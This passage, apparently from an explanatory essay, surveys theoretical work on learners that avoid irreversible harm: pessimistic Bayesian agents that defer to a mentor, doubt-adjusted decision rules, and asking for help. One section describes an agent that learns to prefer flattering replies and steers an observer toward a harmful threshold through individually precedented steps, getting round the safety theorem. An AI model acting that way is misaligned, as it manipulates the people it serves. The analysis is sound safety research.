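The bound is useful only if people learn quickly enough. In the month-long study of misinformation, people did better while the AI was helping them, but their independent reasoning didn't improve. They may have had less reason to practise than the doctor, who has to make every estimate personally. If a doctor never learned, φ would stay at 1 and the bound could grow in proportion to the horizon. A patient algorithm built on the assumption that the doctor would learn would keep ordering the first test, and each patient's expected squared error would be 0.16 higher than without it.

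## A learner that assumes the worst and asks a mentor

Caps and resets can't undo a decision an adviser's user has already made, and most regret bounds assume later rounds can make up for earlier mistakes. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent designed to avoid irreversible mistakes throughout its lifetime. The agent judges a plan by the worst result it considers plausible, and it lets a *mentor*, either a person or a program known to be safe, choose some of its actions.

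### How the agent chooses

The agent's hypothesis class is a finite or countably infinite list of *world-models*. Each world-model predicts the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far, so it can represent users who change, react to the agent or remember the agent's actions from long ago. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent starts by giving every model a positive probability, then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule.

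In each round, it follows three steps:

1. It ranks the models by probability and keeps the most probable ones, stopping once their total exceeds β. This number, just below 1, sets how pessimistic the agent is.
2. It works out each plan's expected discounted reward under every model it has kept, and takes the lowest figure as the plan's value. It prefers the plan with the highest value.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to its current beliefs, and calculates what following that mentor would be worth in that world. If the result beats its own plan by more than a random positive amount, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

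### Three models of one user

Suppose an assistant sends a user a plain summary each day, which is worth 0.5. It could send a personal nudge instead, but has never tried one. It has three models of the user, which agree about summaries and disagree about nudges:

| Model | Probability | Value per day of sending nudges |
|---|---|---|
| Small benefit | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| Large benefit | 0.37 | 0.9 |
| Harm | 0.03 | 0.1 from the first nudge on, even if the nudges stop |

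An agent that averages over the models values nudges at about 0.70 and sends them. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 also sends nudges, because the first two models have a combined weight of 0.97 and it drops the third. With β = 0.98 it keeps all three, so the worst-case value of a nudge is 0.1 and it sends summaries instead. More days of summaries won't change this, because all three models predict what happens on those days equally well.

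The mentor can change the agent's behavior. Suppose the agent thinks the mentor is equally likely to be someone who always sends nudges or someone who never does, and the random amount in step 3 is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. The agent then defers to the mentor on about 5% of days. If the mentor sends a nudge and the day goes well, this refutes the harm model, and the agent starts sending nudges too. If the mentor sends a summary, the agent concludes that this mentor never sends nudges and stops deferring.

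A pessimistic agent can also stop ruling out the nudge before anyone has tried one. Suppose the harm model is right about nudges but slightly wrong about summaries, and each day it gives the user's actual replies 10% less probability than the other models do. After four days its own probability has fallen from 3% to 1.99%. The other two models' probabilities now add up to more than 0.98, so the agent drops the harm model and sends the nudge. A completely true model would not keep losing probability this way, because on average no other model predicts better. The danger arises when the only model in the class that predicts the harm is wrong about something else.

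### What the theorems guarantee

Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's world-models include the true one, that its mentor-models include the mentor's actual policy, and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum. They prove that, with probability 1, the agent's own policy is in the limit at least as valuable as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero.

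Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem concerns *unprecedented events*. An event is anything that a program of limited complexity could recognise from the record of actions, observations and rewards. For each such event, the class of world-models must contain one that matches the true model until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. They ensure this by including every world-model that a program can run within certain time and memory limits.

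Until the event happens, the doom model and the true model make the same predictions, so no evidence can separate them. While the agent keeps the doom model, any action that would cause the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else or defers. It can drop the doom model only if bad luck makes the true model look very improbable, and the chance that the true model's probability ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. It follows that

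P(the agent ever causes the event for the first time) ≤ (1 − β) / w,

where w is the starting probability of the doom model. To keep this risk below δ = 1% when w is 0.001, β must be at least 0.99999.

This guarantee is stronger than a regret bound because the risk does not grow with the horizon. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it. But they need some idea of w to choose β, and w may be tiny for an event that takes a long program to recognise. The proof also covers an event only while its doom model holds more than 1 − β of the belief, so at β = 0.99 it can cover fewer than 100 doom models at a time.

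### When the mentor is the misjudged user

For many of the systems described earlier, the obvious mentor is the user. If that user keeps scrolling through a feed they would rather leave, some of the mentor's own choices are harmful. Once the mentor has caused an event, the theorem no longer limits the agent from causing it too. The performance guarantee doesn't help either if the reward is time spent or thumbs-up ratings, because it only ensures that the agent collects at least as much of that reward as the mentor would.

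The performance guarantee also compares the agent with the mentor from the current moment onward, so someone who has come to depend on an adviser may set a lower standard than they would have a year earlier. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) criticises such comparisons because an agent that has already ruined everything counts as successful if it makes the best of what is left.

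An independent expert would be a better mentor. Cohen and Hutter point out that such a mentor only has to avoid causing the harm personally, whereas a supervisor with a stop button must be able to recognise a dangerous plan.

### Harm from steps that each have a precedent

In principle, the theorem covers harm that builds up gradually, because "the user has followed the last thousand suggestions" is an event with a first occurrence. But the event has to be visible in the record, and a person's loss of confidence in their own judgment may not be.

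Another gap follows from Cohen and Hutter's example of a mentor who chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin. Suppose the actions are a flattering reply, with a reward of 1, and a plain one, with a reward of ½. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent chooses the better-rewarded action, here the flattering reply, more than half the time, whatever β is. They see this as partly good news, since it shows that the agent can outperform its mentor.

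Suppose an observer is testing whether the replies come from a fair coin, and let the event be that the observer becomes 99% sure they don't. This would be unlikely if the mentor chose every reply, but with the agent it is certain to happen eventually. By the safety theorem, an agent with β close enough to 1 will almost never give the reply that causes the event, so the mentor must nearly always give it. Because the theorem only prevents the agent from taking this last step, the agent can still bring the observer close to 99% through steps that all have precedents, and an innocent choice by the mentor then completes the harm.

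### The cost of computing it

The class of models can be large enough that it is harmless to assume it contains the true one, for example if it includes every model that a computer could simulate. The agent's beliefs are then generally intractable to compute. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates the agent, but its planning step goes through every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards, up to the length at which discounting makes later rewards negligible. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, that length is 459 rounds. Even with only two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are more than 10^414 such sequences.

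A designer could make the problem manageable by using a small class, but would again be assuming that a short list of models contains the truth. Cohen and Hutter also give no bound on how long the agent takes to match its mentor. They note that regret bounds are impossible in fully general environments, because a learner may fall into a trap before it can know the trap exists.

### An agent that doubts all its models

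The pessimistic agent assumes that one of its models is true. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) studies an agent that suspects all of its models are false, and suspects this more strongly the worse they fit the data.

Take again the recommender that allows an item only two click rates, 0.2 and 0.6. Suppose the item's true rate is 0.4, and the recommender could instead show a reliable item that is worth 0.5 every time. If the recommender assumes that one of its two rates must be correct, it settles on 0.6, which fits the clicks better than 0.2, and keeps showing the first item. It then averages 0.4 instead of the 0.5 it would get from the reliable item.

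Lanzani's agent values an action under a model q at

the minimum over p of [ expected reward under p + K(p, q) / λ ],

and averages these values over its belief. Here p is any alternative distribution of results, K(p, q) is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model, and λ is the agent's level of doubt. When λ is close to zero, alternatives that differ from the model carry a heavy penalty and the agent simply trusts its models. When λ is large, it prepares for results far worse than they predict. The level of doubt depends on the record:

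λ = (average misfit per round) / c

The misfit is the logarithm of the ratio of the record's probability under the best distribution in a much wider set to its probability under the best model in the class. The constant c sets how much misfit the agent tolerates.

In the example, the misfit is about 0.081 for each showing of the first item. With c = 0.05, a recommender that has shown only that item has a λ of 1.62 and values the item at 0.40 instead of 0.6, so it switches to the reliable item. Its model fits the reliable item's results perfectly, so the average misfit and λ fall, and the first item looks attractive again. In the long run, the recommender shows each item half the time and averages 0.45. For values of c up to 0.1, the average in this example is exactly c below the reliable item's 0.5.

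Lanzani proves more generally that, for any decision problem and any small margin, some value of c keeps the long-run average payoff within that margin of the best payoff that any action guarantees. The same rule loses little payoff when one of the models is nearly right. Rules that react to misfit much faster or much more slowly lack one of these two properties in some problems.

The switching can also produce long cycles. Lanzani uses it to explain why a central bank might alternate between a cautious policy, whose effects its models explain well, and an aggressive one, whose effects they don't.

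This agent keeps checking its model, unlike the bandit algorithm, which tests its linear model once and then commits. But the agent responds only to errors that appear in its data. The music app that locked in to familiar songs predicted their scores correctly, so its doubt would fade to nothing and it would stay locked in. Doubt can also make a bias worse. Lanzani describes a buyer who doesn't realise that sellers with better goods ask higher prices, and therefore bids too low. Doubt makes staying out of the market even more attractive to the buyer. The agent also learns by repeating its mistakes. In the example, it shows the worse item half a million times in a million rounds, which would be unacceptable if a single showing could do lasting harm.

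### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A learner with a mentor can work without a model of the world. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding it in every round. The agent never sees the probabilities and can only ask the mentor what to do. It should need to ask less and less often. The main assumption, *local generalization*, is that copying what the mentor did in a situation at distance d lowers the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × d, for some constant L.

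This assumption alone is not enough. Suppose each situation is described by a number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is right, and the agent learns nothing about the others by asking about one. With L = 1, a wrong action adds 0.000025 on average to the risk of catastrophe. An agent that guesses for a million rounds and is wrong in half of them has about a four in a million chance of avoiding catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in the worst case, catastrophe is nearly certain for any agent whose rate of asking goes to zero, even when the mentor is perfectly safe.

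But if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, both the total added risk and the fraction of rounds in which the agent asks for help go to zero as the horizon grows. The agent occasionally asks at random, which limits how often it mispredicts the mentor. It also asks whenever it has no record of the mentor taking the predicted action in a similar situation, which limits the harm from each misprediction. If one number describes each situation, the rates in the 2025 paper give about 32 mispredictions in a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each adds at most 0.001 to the risk, for a total of about 0.03, and the agent asks about 32,000 questions.

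The guarantee weakens quickly as situations get more complicated. If it takes ten numbers to describe a situation, the same calculation gives about 530,000 questions in a million rounds and an added risk of up to 0.53.

In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended this to agents that also have to earn rewards in a world where some mistakes are permanent. They proved that the agent's average shortfall from the mentor goes to zero. Both are compared from the same starting point, so the shortfall includes the effects of early damage. The designer no longer needs a true model of the users, but does need a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and the mentor's policy must depend only on the current situation. If the mentor is a user whose habits change, the designer again needs a correct model of that user, or at least a description of each situation that includes the changes.

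### Models that are only partly specified

A learner can also use models that leave out whatever the designer can't predict. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), a model assigns each action a set of possible distributions of results instead of a single one. The model is true if the actual distribution always lies in the set, even if it varies. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot that can assign fixed probabilities to how objects behave, but may only be able to assign ranges to how people behave, since that can depend on their earlier dealings with the robot.

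Suppose one of the robot's models states only that if it asks before tidying, the person will be satisfied at least 70% of the time. This can be true of people who drift, react or try to steer the robot. The model guarantees a value of 0.7, and regret measures the shortfall from that:

regret = T × (highest value that the model guarantees) − (reward earned)

A robot with low regret therefore averages close to 0.7 or better if the statement is true. If several models are true, it does nearly as well as the best of their guarantees. But if tidying without asking would satisfy the person 90% of the time, a robot that never finds this out has no regret by this measure.

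Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved that regret grows roughly as √T for certain bandits in which linear equations define the sets. Appel and Kosoy reduced the dependence on the dimension of the class from its square to the dimension itself. They also proved a bound for tasks that the agent repeats in separate episodes, with H steps, S states and A actions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret after T episodes is at most

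H × √(S³ × A × T).

With 10 steps, 10 states and 5 actions, this bound is about 707√T. After a million episodes, the average shortfall could still be 0.71 per episode, compared with a guaranteed value of at most 1. After 100 million, the shortfall is at most 0.07. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and the paper leaves open whether an efficient one can achieve a √T rate.

These results need only partial descriptions of the user, but at least one in the class has to be true. Appel and Kosoy prefer this to bounds like the one with the term ε√d × T. Those bounds typically require a model to be approximately right everywhere, while realistic approximations often fail outside particular regions. Their guarantee for repeated tasks also assumes that each episode starts afresh, so it doesn't cover permanent harm.

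Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a working agent of this kind for very simple tasks. In one test, the agent chose repeatedly between two options, one with a 70% chance of a reward of 1 and the other with a 30% chance. In risky worlds, the better-paying option also had some chance of a reward of −1,000. The agent assigned no probability to the world being risky and assumed the worse case, while Bayesian agents started with a probability:

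| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Assumes the worst | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Assumes the worst | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Assuming the worst gave no advantage over a Bayesian agent with the right expectation, but it prevented most of the catastrophes caused by a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong expectation. In the mostly safe worlds, it led to about a hundred times as much regret. The options there differ by 0.4, so a regret of 39.6 means the agent chose the worse option 99 times.

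In another test, the agent had only ranges for the success rates of two options, 0.3 to 0.7 for the first and 0.4 to 0.8 for the second, and had to allow for the rates changing every round. It always chose the second option, which had the higher minimum, and would have done so even if the first had kept succeeding more often. Aryal and colleagues defend this as the right behaviour if an opponent might be setting a trap. If there is no opponent and the true rates stay at 0.7 and 0.4, the agent's success rate stays 0.3 below the best available for as long as it runs.
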